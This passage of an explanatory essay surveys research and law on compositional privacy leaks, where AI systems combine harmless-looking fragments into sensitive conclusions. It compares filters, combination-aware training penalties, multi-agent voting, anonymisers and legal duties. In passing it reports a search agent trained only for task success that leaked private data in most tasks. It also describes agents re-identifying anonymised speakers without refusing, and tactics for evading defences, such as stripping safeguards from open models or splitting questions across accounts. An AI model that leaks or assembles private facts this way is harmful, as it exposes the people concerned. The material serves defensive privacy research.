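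This is a strong result for a per-output filter, but the filter had two advantages. It knew what each task permitted, which a company would have to specify for every task its assistant might perform. The scoring also favoured it, because an answer that revealed the counselling and the clinic but not the date didn't count as a disclosure. The researchers also didn't test whether a reader could infer the secret from what was left. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, recipients often could, even when the assistant had named nothing sensitive.

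Filters that aren't tailored to the task have done much worse. Suleymanov and colleagues tested two current safety classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, on answers from 13 models. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are sensitive with the share of sensitive answers that are flagged. Out of a perfect score of 1, Llama Guard 4 averaged 0.01 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard 0.17. Even with no false alarms, those scores would mean Llama Guard 4 caught about one sensitive answer in 200 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard about one in 11. Without any protection, 78% of the models' answers counted as sensitive, so a filter that flagged every answer would have scored about 0.88.

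The low scores partly reflect what the test counts as sensitive. Its questions come from *A Benchmark for Semantic Sensitive Information in LLMs' Outputs* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which collected 10,830 of them, mostly of the form "Why did somebody do something?" One of the paper's examples of a sensitive personal attribute is a statement that Taylor Swift has been vocal in supporting Democratic candidates. A filter that lets this through may be working as intended, since she expressed that support in public. The labels are also uncertain, because people who checked the automated judge on unprotected answers from GPT-5 agreed with its full verdict only 77% of the time. So these two classifiers don't recognise this broad category of content, but their scores don't measure how well either would detect a sentence about an employee's job search.

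Suleymanov and colleagues' own safeguard, which uses a critic and an editor, also works on one answer at a time. It reduced the share of sensitive answers from 78% to 51%, but most of that drop came from its first step, an instruction to be careful, which alone brought the share down to 55%. The criticism and rewriting removed only another 4 percentage points. The instruction also lowered the average usefulness score from 6.04 to 5.55 out of 10, and the criticism and rewriting lowered it slightly further, to 5.45. The whole procedure took two to four times as much computing as an ordinary answer.

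Results varied widely between the models behind this average. For GPT-5, the instruction reduced sensitive answers from 48% to 37%, and editing reduced them further to 28%. GPT-5's answers also became slightly longer, because it tended to explain a delicate point instead of deleting it. For GPT-OSS-20B, editing brought no improvement over the instruction, and for Llama 3.3 8B the share of sensitive answers rose from 23% to 27%. An editor of this kind may become more useful as models improve, but it still has only the question and the draft, so it would have found nothing wrong with the $1,090,000 in the answer about the team of nine.

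### Small leaks over many tasks

Even when every leak is a plain statement that a filter could catch, leaks accumulate over time at a low error rate. The rising violation rates for GPT-5 that Schneier on Security quoted come from *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025). The researchers invented ten people with about 147 personal facts each and had models write messages for them, such as a loan application or a note to a landlord. GPT-5 had also decided which facts each recipient should or shouldn't get, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

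A fact counts as violated if it appears even once in a message where it doesn't belong, so the violation rate can only rise as messages accumulate. GPT-5's rate rose from 9.6% after 40 messages to 25.1% after 200, when it had written each message five times. If every fact had the same independent chance of leaking in each message, the rate would have reached about 40%. The lower figure suggests that some facts leaked repeatedly while others rarely did.

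To keep the chance that a given fact ever escapes below 1% over 200 messages, the assistant and its filter together could let that fact through only about once in 20,000 messages. A test on a few hundred messages would be too small to show whether a filter was that good.

Asking models to share less can also make them leave out facts that recipients need. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate of the eight models, at 14.8%, but it included only 43.9% of the needed facts. Qwen-3 32B included 57.6% of them and had a violation rate of 69.1%. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions, it withheld more of the facts recipients needed as well as more of those they shouldn't have had. The models usually identified the relevant area of a person's life but made mistakes about which details to share. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed,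 along with 14.3% of those it shouldn't have had.

The count covers only facts that a message stated in full, so it leaves out anything a recipient could infer. It also includes leaks to different recipients, who may never compare what they know. A landlord who learns that a tenant's nursing licence has been suspended probably won't meet the emergency-room clerk who learns about the same person's withheld bonus. But the messages in the test also went to a benefits coordinator, a performance review committee and an occupational health nurse, who are more likely to talk because they could all work for the same employer. A filter that checks each message alone can't detect what these three have received in total.

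## Defences that look at the whole combination, and what they cost

A combination-aware defence judges an output together with what the system has already released, or with what the recipient probably knows. It could give a questioner either of the two salary totals and then refuse the other. To do that, it needs a record of earlier releases, which a per-output filter doesn't have, and some way to tell which combinations reveal something sensitive. Research agents are a good test case because a single agent sends all the web searches for a task, so a developer can examine the whole series.

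### Penalising the search that completes the picture

Gurung and colleagues, whose agent revealed Lee's Market's 15% growth through the order of its searches, built 1,001 research tasks of this kind. They used synthetic documents from three companies and a fixed collection of public web pages, and 790 of the tasks require both sources. Each task is a chain of questions in which one answer becomes part of a later question. For instance, once the agent has found the 15% in a private report, it may have to find the year in which Instagram's "content share" was 15%, and the obvious search for that year contains the private figure.

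The researchers deliberately chose such questions. For each question that linked two documents, a model wrote two or three trial searches, and the researchers dropped the question if none of the searches contained the linking detail. An agent can solve the tasks without revealing anything, but the leakage rates come from a stress test, so they are probably higher than ordinary office research would produce.

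A second model plays the observer, who sees only the agent's web searches. It tries to guess what the agent is researching, answer questions about the company's private information, and state private facts without being given any questions. A task counts as a leak if the observer gets at least one private fact at least partly right. Guesses about the research question count separately.

Six models without special training leaked in 9.7% to 42.9% of tasks. Telling them to avoid revealing searches cut leakage from 9.7% to 1.9% for Gemma 4 31B but left it at about 40% for StepFun-3.5-Flash. Leakage for Qwen3-4B, a small model, fell from 34.0% to 25.5%, apparently because the model searched the web less, but the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 48.7% to 44.5%.

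Gurung and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only progress on the task, the model solved 59.3% of tasks but leaked in 51.8%. It learned to make 7.4 web searches per task instead of 3.8, which gave the observer more searches to draw inferences from. A developer who measured only task success would have seen an improvement and missed the leaks.

Their remedy adds a penalty for revealing searches. Let *P*(*Q*) be the estimated probability that a list of searches *Q* reveals something private. The agent sends its searches in batches. For a new batch *w*, let *W* be all the batches sent so far on the current question and the one before it, including *w*. There are two penalties:

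- direct = max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5)
- in context = max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* without *w*), 0.5))

The agent receives the larger of the direct penalty and the penalty in context. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the earlier searches score 0.3, the new batch scores 0.4 on its own, and all of them together score 0.9. The direct penalty is zero, but the penalty in context is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A filter that applied the same limit to each batch separately would have let everything through. If the earlier searches had already scored 0.8, the penalty would be only 0.1, because the agent is penalised only for what the new batch adds. Training can therefore single out the searches that raised the combined score.

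The estimates come from a small model trained on a larger model's judgments, and they are rough. In a test, the small model flagged 76.3% of the revealing lists, and 62.5% of the lists it flagged were revealing. The estimates were still good enough to train the agent. With both rewards, the agent solved 58.1% of tasks and leaked in 6.5%.

The agent made 5.1 searches per task, more than before training, so it didn't achieve this by searching less. But only 16.8% of its searches named the company, down from 42.9%, and only 5.3% contained a percentage, down from 17.3%. All the test tasks concerned a company absent from the training tasks, so the agent hadn't simply memorised which names to avoid.

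To test whether the context mattered, the researchers retrained the agent with only the direct penalty, and leakage was 15.1%. When they penalised only what a batch added beyond its own score, leakage was 14.5%. The agent solved about as many tasks each time. This is good evidence that judging the whole set of searches prevents leaks that judging each batch alone misses. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the direct penalty also covered some small combinations, because a batch can contain several searches.

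Two other small models showed the same pattern, except that privacy-aware training increased leakage in one of them, Gemma 3 4B. Before training, this model hardly used the web, solved 7.4% of tasks and leaked information in 0.7%. Privacy-aware training raised these figures to 18.9% and 3.7%, because an agent that starts searching can reveal more. Training for task success alone raised leakage to 18.8%.

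### A stricter judge and a simpler remedy

StepFun-3.5-Flash was both the observer and the judge in these tests, and it had also supplied the judgments used for the penalty. The agent might therefore have learned to avoid only the leaks that StepFun detects. To check, Gurung and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on 100 of the test tasks.

| Training of the agent | Leaks found by StepFun | Leaks found by Opus 4.7 | Research question guessed by Opus 4.7 |
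|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 52.0% | 96.3% |
| Task success only | 49.7% | 75.7% | 99.0% |
| Task success and privacy | 7.3% | 14.3% | 75.7% |

Opus found more leaks throughout, so the headline figure of 6.5% depends on a fairly weak observer. Leakage still fell by 73% when measured with Opus, compared with 81% with StepFun. But even after privacy-aware training, Opus could still infer what the agent was researching in three-quarters of tasks (last column), and a company considering a takeover may need to keep the research question itself secret.

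A much simpler defence used software to strip each web search of the company's name and any other named items the agent had seen in private documents. This cut the untrained agent's leakage from 34.0% to 11.6%, about four-fifths of the reduction that privacy-aware training achieved, and left the share of solved tasks unchanged. Removing every named item cut leakage to 3.8%, but the agent then solved only 42.5% of tasks. Combining the first method with privacy-aware training gave 2.0% leakage with 57.5% of tasks solved.

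This software works even though it edits one search at a time, because so many of the revealing combinations include the company's name and are no longer revealing without it. It also has an advantage over an ordinary filter because it keeps a list of what the agent has read.

If leaks were independent, an agent that leaked in 6.5% of tasks would have a 49% chance of leaking at least once in ten tasks. Gurung and colleagues examined each task's searches separately, so they didn't measure what an observer could learn by comparing searches from several tasks for the same company.

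### Agents that consult each other

Patil and colleagues tried several defences for cases like John's, in which no single system holds the secret. Their 119 scenarios included harmless combinations as well as sensitive ones. The questioner, Qwen3-32B, started with a correct plan for what to ask and which systems to ask. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of sensitive conclusions the questioner failed to reach, and the second is the share of harmless ones it reached.

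| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about its own table | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| With a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| With the list and its own past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Anticipating the questioner's aim | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
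| Voting several times by itself | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Consulting the other agents | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

In the first row, the two figures for Qwen add up to 100%, as do the two for Gemini. This means the questioner failed about a third of the time whether the conclusion was sensitive or harmless, so these agents weren't telling the two apart. About a third of the harmless requests were already failing before anybody added a defence, so only the failures beyond that count against the defence.

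A record of past questions raised the share of blocked conclusions from 75.9% to 92.1% for GPT-5 but helped little for Qwen or Gemini. Such a record evidently isn't enough unless the model can work out what the past questions imply.

One defence uses an agent that anticipates the questioner's aim, estimating what the questioner already knows and what the next answer would add. The agent blocked at least 88.8% of sensitive conclusions with every model. The share of harmless conclusions it let through was lower than with plain reasoning, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 13 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.

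Agents that consult each other share the questions they have received and the answers they have given, then vote, and a single objection blocks an answer. They blocked 86.5% to 89.9% of sensitive conclusions and let through slightly more harmless ones than plain reasoning did. In one scenario, Alice wants to know which employees flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. Agents that anticipated her aim gave her the list of passengers but refused every question after that. Agents that consulted each other also answered her next question, about how the flights were paid for, and refused only the last two.

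Part of this success may come from the voting rule. Under the same single-objection rule, a single agent that voted several times without seeing other agents' records blocked sensitive conclusions even more often for Qwen and Gemini. But it also let through fewer harmless conclusions, with a drop of 13 points for Qwen and 9 for Gemini. The shared record may therefore help mainly by showing an agent when its answer would not complete a sensitive set.

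In every row but the first, somebody had told the agents which combinations were sensitive. A company could write such a list for salaries, but nobody could have written one for the message about Egypt's debt and the Suez Canal, because the revealing combination included an old newspaper article. Even with the list, no defence reliably blocked sensitive scenarios while allowing harmless ones. When Patil and colleagues paired each sensitive scenario with a harmless one, the agents handled both correctly in at most 61.8% of pairs.

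### When the task needs the pieces

Defences have done much worse on TOP-Bench, where the assistant needs the same records that hold the fragments. Qiao and colleagues tried three instructions. One limited the answer to what the task required, another limited it to what suited the recipient and purpose, and the third told the model to follow privacy law and policy. With reasoning off, four models leaked in 89.4% of cases without an instruction and in 86.7% to 88.0% with one. With reasoning on, the first instruction reduced leakage the most, from 81.4% to 69.8%, but it also lowered the share of completed tasks from 97.9% to 94.2%. The instruction about law and policy reduced leakage to 73.3% without lowering completion.

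Qiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, first on examples of safe and useful answers and then on pairs of answers, one safe and one flawed, so that it learned to prefer the safe one. On a separate set of 500 cases with reasoning off, leakage fell from 78.4% to 71.2% after the first stage and to 64.8% after the second. With instructions alone, leakage on the same cases was 74.0%. Completion fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%, so the model wasn't simply refusing. The 64.8% isn't comparable with the 69.8% on the main test, because the separate cases produced less leakage to begin with. The researchers trained only one model and didn't test it with reasoning on.

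Training removed about four-fifths of the leaks in MosaicLeaks and about a sixth in TOP-Bench. The methods, models and tasks all differ. In MosaicLeaks, the agent searches for public documents, which rarely requires the company's name, so it could leave the name out with little effect on the search. In TOP-Bench, the agent reports on several records and has to discuss them, and the fragments of the secret appear alongside the facts the user asked for. Expense reports are probably closer to the TOP-Bench task.

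### Rewriting text before anyone reads it

People can also protect their own writing before they publish it. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses models' ability to guess personal traits to find and remove the clues in a text. One model guesses the author's age, home town and other traits, and explains which words it relied on. A second model rewrites those words. The process repeats until the first model can no longer guess the traits or the process reaches a set number of rounds. After three rounds, the share of correct guesses fell from 66.3% to 45.3%.

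The repetition matters because a text often contains more clues than a reader needs. In one of their examples, somebody writes "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25". Either sentence is enough to work out the person's age, so a tool that removes only one doesn't protect it, even though a test that counts deleted words would give the tool half credit. Removing one clue may be enough when the conclusion depends on a combination, but if several clues each reveal it on their own, the writer has to remove them all.

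Later methods try to keep more of what the writer wanted to say. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lists all the clues that together support a guess about each trait, then identifies which ones the message needs. The method removes the clues the message doesn't need and either keeps the others or makes them vaguer. The researchers compared it with earlier tools on two sets of Reddit-style comments, using a usefulness score from 0 to 1 that combines meaning, readability, freedom from invented content and word overlap with the original.

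| Version of the text | Traits guessed, PersonalReddit | Usefulness | Traits guessed, SynthPAI | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 1.00 | 60.7% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's commercial tool | 41.1% | 0.83 | 49.9% | 0.81 |
| Staab and colleagues | 36.5% | 0.79 | 33.4% | 0.72 |
| Shen and colleagues | 35.3% | 0.92 | 41.0% | 0.92 |

The newer method kept more of the text on both datasets, but the older method protected people better on SynthPAI. Measuring usefulness by word overlap also favours any method that changes little of the text.

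Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, also give the rewriting model a list of the words that most influenced the guess and a step-by-step account of how the guesser reached it. On SynthPAI, with GPT-4o both rewriting and guessing, their method reduced correct guesses from 70.6% to 33.9%, while Staab and colleagues' method reduced them to 41.9%. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, the new method scored 86.7 out of 100 for usefulness and the old one 88.3. On the paper's other dataset, the two methods protected text about equally well when GPT-4o did both jobs.

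Rewriting seems to work less well for traits with few possible values. In another of Yan and colleagues' tests, it cut correct guesses about location from 73.6% to 6.9%, but those about gender only from 79.3% to 52.8%. The gender result is close to chance, so an average over several traits can never approach zero, and a rate of 35% may include many lucky guesses.

### Whole accounts and web searches

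These methods treat each text separately, so they don't protect against someone combining several texts. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) report in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* that, in an earlier study of Reddit users, the right author was among the top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with sixteen. Small habits of punctuation and phrasing remain in every post and become recognisable when many posts are combined.

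Ma and colleagues' software writes several new versions of each post, then chooses one based on the whole account. It prefers versions that make one half of the account look less like the other half and more like other people's accounts. They tested this on 250 bloggers by trying to match one set of sixteen posts to another set by the same person. The right blogger was among the top eight candidates 61.4% of the time, compared with 83.6% and 94.0% for two methods that rewrite each post separately.

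They also ran their software without the step that considers the whole account. The new posts were about as accurate and fluent, but the accounts were easier to link, so the gain came mainly from judging the posts together, as in MosaicLeaks. However, 61.4% is far above the 3.2% that random guessing would achieve, and the risk kept rising as the number of posts grew. The software makes an account harder to connect to its owner's other writing, but it preserves the meaning of the posts, so a post that named a disease still named it afterwards. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that making one person's posts resemble other people's could lead somebody to blame the wrong person.

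Stronger disguises do more damage to the text. In *I Am No One* (2026), rewriting posts according to a profile of the author's style cut a standard score for identifying authors from 66.5 to 26.0 out of 100. A strict form of differential privacy cut it to about 7 but made the text almost unreadable. A measure of how unnatural the writing looks to a language model was about 8,770 for this text, compared with 42 for the rewritten posts.

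Agents that search the web are a harder test because they can compare a text with other public information. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published and kept the 53 in which an agent had already identified the speaker or a small group that included the speaker. They then tested three agents on anonymized versions, and none refused the request. The agents identified 26 to 40 of the 53 after a standard tool removed names and similar details, and 10 to 12 after Staab and colleagues' method was used.

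Li and colleagues' own method first uses a model with web search to find which details could identify each speaker. It blanks those out, writes several sets of replacements and tests each set for privacy and usefulness. The best versions left 0 to 7 of the 53 speakers identifiable.

They also measured what a researcher would lose by counting how many of 4,758 connections between a person's background and opinions remained. Interviews are useful partly because they contain these connections. The best versions kept 72.0% to 76.1%. Losing the rest is hard to avoid, since the connection between an unusual job and an unusual opinion is valuable to a researcher for the same reason that it identifies the speaker.

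### What the other side already knows

Defenders can test a text against an agent with web search instead of guessing what auxiliary knowledge an attacker might have. The test covers information that is public now, but not what a colleague remembers, what a data broker sells privately or what somebody will publish next year.

In MosaicLeaks, for example, the trained agent mostly stopped naming the company in its searches, but a search provider that bills the company knows its name anyway. One test partly allowed for this by giving the observer private questions that named the company. The observer found a full answer in 3.5% of tasks, down from 18.7% before training. A provider that also knew about the company's suppliers and recent hires might do better.

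Questioners can also divide their questions between accounts, getting one salary total through each when a defence refuses to give both to the same account. Patil and colleagues' agents could keep track of everything they had told the questioner because the experiment had only one questioner and let all the agents share their records. In practice, a pharmacy and an insurer may use different AI companies, and neither would see the other's answers.

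### The record that the defence needs

A defence that considers past answers together has to store them, or at least what they revealed. Ordinary text has no equivalent of differential privacy's running total of privacy loss, so agents that consult each other share the actual questions and answers.

Sharing a record for the vote brings together facts that the separate systems had kept apart. Suppose the questioner has already learned John's name and purchases and now asks the insurer's agent about his claims. To vote, that agent reads the shared record and compares it with its own table. It now has all the facts needed to draw the conclusion about John's heart, which no system had before. Refusing the question keeps the conclusion from the questioner, but an employee who can read the insurer's logs may be able to draw it. Patil and colleagues measured the loss of harmless answers but did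 not measure this risk.

A stronger defence tends to need a more intrusive record. The systems must link accounts to the same person to catch somebody who uses two, which rules out anonymous use. They must also keep the record for more than a month to catch somebody who waits a month between questions. The resulting record would be much like the FBI's rap sheets, but it would hold everyone's questions to every assistant.

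Disguising the stored record makes it less useful, because a personal assistant needs the same features that reveal who wrote something. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) found that a model imitated people's writing well when it had their past tweets, but much less well when it had anonymised versions.

Some defences avoid a central record. Gurung and colleagues' penalty uses lists of searches only during training, on synthetic documents, so the company that later uses the agent doesn't need to keep a log for it. Their redaction software needs a list of what the agent has read, but it could delete that list when the task ends. Writers who want to protect a whole account can keep their posts on their own computers. Li and colleagues found that openly available Qwen models, which people can run themselves, kept at least as much useful content as a commercial model at a similar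 level of privacy. Staab and colleagues found that small local models beat commercial anonymising tools. But a record on one person's computer can't protect a secret that somebody else's posts help to reveal.

### Models without safeguards

Any defence that relies on the questioner's own model to refuse is limited, because people can run openly available models on their own computers and remove the safeguards, or choose a model that never had any. Yan and colleagues tried adding text to a post to make models decline to guess, and this worked very well on several open models. The method works only if the attacker's model reacts to the added text, and it doesn't stop a human reader.

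Withholding or rewriting a fact can protect the writer even when the observer's model has no safeguards, because no model can use a clue it never receives. The protection depends instead on how good the model is at guessing. But a published text stays available while models improve, and the writer can't rewrite copies that other people have saved. A model released a few years later may guess what no model could when the text was posted, and it can also search what other people have published since.

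## Where the law could place the duty: collecting, inferring, disclosing or using

A safeguard built into one model can't stop somebody who uses another, but a law can apply to that person. Lawmakers could place the duty on collecting, inferring, disclosing or using the information. In the expense-report example, the assistant collects the calendar, the contacts and the search history, infers that the employee is job-hunting and discloses this to the manager, who may use it to refuse a promotion.

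### Collecting

The Justice Department's 2025 rule on selling Americans' data to China, Russia and four other countries mostly applies only once a collection is large enough. eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), part of the government's online edition of its regulations, sets these limits:

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
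| Other large-scale molecular data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

Above these limits, Americans may not sell the data to those countries or to people and companies tied to them. Jobs, supplier contracts and investments that would give them access must meet security requirements, and are banned if they involve genomes or other molecular data.

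Regulating size has the advantage that nobody has to predict what could be inferred from the data. An agency that makes a mosaic claim should be able to name the secret and the missing pieces, whereas an official enforcing this rule only has to count people. A large collection is also more likely to include a valuable target and the relatives and colleagues who help to identify them. The Justice Department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) describes journalists who obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker. They traced the movements of tens of thousands of military and national security officials and used them to work out names, homes, family situations and hobbies.

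The size of a dataset is only a rough guide to its danger, though. In another investigation that the department cites, *WIRED* found signals from up to 189 devices inside a German air base that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons. A file on those devices would fall far below the limit of 1,000. The rule therefore sets no minimum for locations inside areas on an official list, or for data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

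Parts of the rule deal with combination directly. A Social Security number is not a covered identifier by itself, but it becomes one when linked to a name. A list of device addresses becomes covered if the buyer asked for devices that had used the wireless network of a restaurant in a particular government building, because the request reveals where the owners go. When a file mixes several kinds of data, the lowest limit for any of them applies, according to the department's fact sheet, *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*. Financial records on 5,000 people would be under the limit by themselves, but apparently not in a file that also had the locations of 900 phones.

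The rule does little about the agents that compile dossiers, since it excludes data that is lawfully public in government records or widely distributed media. Its limit is also based on the number of people covered, so a dossier on one person falls below it however much the dossier contains. Lowering the limit to one would catch more but would also cover many harmless sales, including sales of anonymised data.

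### Inferring

European law comes closer to regulating inferences. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids organisations from processing data about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The question in case C-184/20 was whether this ban covers data that reveal such things only indirectly.

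A Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and the authorities published the declarations online. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the authorities penalised someone for not filing a declaration, which led to a court case. In that case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU held that publishing a spouse's name could disclose a person's sexual orientation. Neither spouse's name reveals this alone, but a reader with both can usually tell whether the couple are of the same sex.

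The ban therefore covers data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information", as quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the inference may involve comparison or deduction. The ban fits compositional inference well, because a company can't escape it by pointing out that each item was harmless.

It is hard to tell where the ban stops. A hotel that receives a request for a refrigerator and a low-sugar breakfast may hold data about diabetes without realising it. The court gave no figure for how likely the inference has to be, but it doesn't require certainty. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though a customer might be buying for somebody else. The ban also covers only the listed subjects, which don't include job-hunting, so the employee in the expense report would have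 to rely on the GDPR's weaker general rules.

A leaked draft of the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its data laws, would have narrowed the ban by limiting sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a protected trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that the statement "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected, but a pattern of visits to a health clinic would not. The European Commission removed the change before publishing its proposal, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the chair of the EU's data protection board said she was "quite relieved".

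The proposal did add an exception for AI. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the version that member states agreed in October 2026. Under that version, sensitive data may remain in training data only if it got there incidentally. A company that finds such data has to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, had objected that the Commission's version of the exception would weaken protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data.

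The objection seems strongest for inferred data. A company can search its training data for the word "diabetes", but not for every set of harmless sentences that implies someone has it. In practice, the duty to keep sensitive data out of outputs would often mean filtering each output separately, which can't stop a reader from combining several answers.

Companies could also rely on a "legitimate interest" to process ordinary personal data for AI without asking for consent. Commentators disagree about how much this would change. noyb (2026), a privacy campaign group, argues that AI companies' interests would generally override people's rights, and that the promised safeguards only repeat existing law. Cornelißen reads the text as keeping the requirement to weigh those interests against the individual's, and notes that many companies already rely on legitimate interest.

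None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Tar (2026), in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, reports that a June 2026 draft from the Parliament's civil liberties committee would have deleted several of the proposals to relax the GDPR.

California lets companies draw inferences but gives people a right to see them. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it to build a profile of somebody's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that businesses must disclose these inferences on request, even those drawn from public records, but needn't reveal a secret algorithm. Disclosure helps people find mistakes. But the Act's right to deletion covers only information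 a business collected from the consumer, so people may be unable to have an inference erased even after they learn of it.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a stronger protection against high-risk inferences, meaning those that are invasive or damaging to someone's reputation, hard to verify, and used for important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify its choice of data and show that the inference was relevant to the decision and its methods were reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

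The reliability test matters because an agent that is right about 90% of people can still be wrong about most of those it flags, as happened at the imaginary firm that investigated all its staff. A firm that had to justify its inferences would have to admit how often its flags were wrong, and the people it had wrongly flagged could challenge the result.

All these approaches depend on someone knowing that an inference was made. But a model may make one in a reasoning trace that nobody keeps, or a manager may make one while reading two lines of a report.

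### Disclosing

A rule about disclosure avoids that problem, because a disclosure usually leaves evidence. In 1998 *La Vanguardia*, a Spanish newspaper, printed official notices that property belonging to Mario Costeja González would be auctioned to recover social security debts. Twelve years later, Google searches for his name still returned the notices, and he complained to the Spanish data protection authority. It rejected his complaint against the newspaper, because the law had required the paper to print the notices, but upheld the one against Google.

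In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that Google had duties of its own, because searching for a person's name gives anyone a structured overview of that person's life, made up of facts that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. This is the American idea of practical obscurity in another form. The duty falls on the company that connects the facts. The remedy is to remove the link from results for the person's name, while the original page stays available to the newspaper's readers.

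But Google still has to consider links one at a time and decide whether each is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. Five links that each pass this test could together reveal an illness, and no single request would remove the combination. Removing a link from search results also doesn't stop an AI agent that goes straight to the newspaper's archive.

American health privacy rules allow a hospital to release patient records in two ways. Under the first, the hospital removes eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, full dates and most details of location. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. Under the second, a qualified expert must document an analysis concluding that the risk of identification is very small, even given other information the recipient could reasonably obtain.

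Following the list is cheap and predictable, which matters to a small clinic that can't afford a statistician, but it can leave a revealing combination of details in the record. Suppose a record still gives a patient's sex, year of birth and the first three digits of a postcode area where 400,000 people live. About 200,000 of them are women, and perhaps 2,500 of those women were born in that year. If the record also mentions a disease that affects one person in 2,500, probably only one woman in the area matches it. Somebody who knows she has the disease could find her record and read the rest of it.

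The expert can take such combinations into account, but the assessment can go out of date as searching gets cheaper. A newspaper report that no recipient would have spent four hours looking for may be reasonably available to one who can use an agent that costs a few dollars. Some experts therefore put an expiry date on their approval, though this doesn't remove copies that people already have. Both routes also address only whether someone can identify the patient. They don't prevent a reader who already knows who a person is from inferring the illness from shopping receipts, which these rules generally don't cover anyway.

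The EU's member states want a similar test for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Cornelißen explains that such data would not count as personal in the hands of a recipient who couldn't identify the people in it, but would count again if that recipient passed it to someone who could. Unlike a fixed list, this test takes account of auxiliary knowledge. However, a company could truthfully say that it can't identify anyone and, a year later, buy a model that can.

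### Using

Daniel Solove, an American law professor, thinks it is a mistake to sort data into sensitive and ordinary kinds. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argues that companies can infer sensitive facts from so much ordinary data that the sensitive category must either cover everything or have arbitrary limits. He wants the law to respond to the harm and risk from what people do with data. For instance, a record of someone buying unscented lotion would need little protection if a shop used it to track stock, but much more if an employer used it to guess who was pregnant.

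*Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from CIPL, a think tank partly funded by companies, makes the related proposal that European rules for sensitive data should depend on actual use, intent and risk of harm. A hospital checking its software for racial bias would then not face the same obstacles as a company profiling people by race. Companies would gain from this change, but bias testing is still a fair example, because nobody can check for unequal treatment without some information about the groups concerned.

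The United States has had a rule of this kind since 1970. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports that outside companies compile about people for purposes such as lending, insurance and employment. An employer now needs an applicant's permission to obtain one and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. That would help the rejected applicant who never learns there was a dossier. But an employer that runs its own agent may fall outside the Act, since no outside company has supplied a report.

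Harm is also hard to see until it has happened. A manager who has read about the job search can give another reason for refusing the promotion, and the employee would have to prove the real one. Some harm doesn't involve a decision at all, as when colleagues find out about an illness.

In February 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly disputed these questions. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government could already buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these scattered, harmless-looking records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans,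 which it described as already illegal, and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates.

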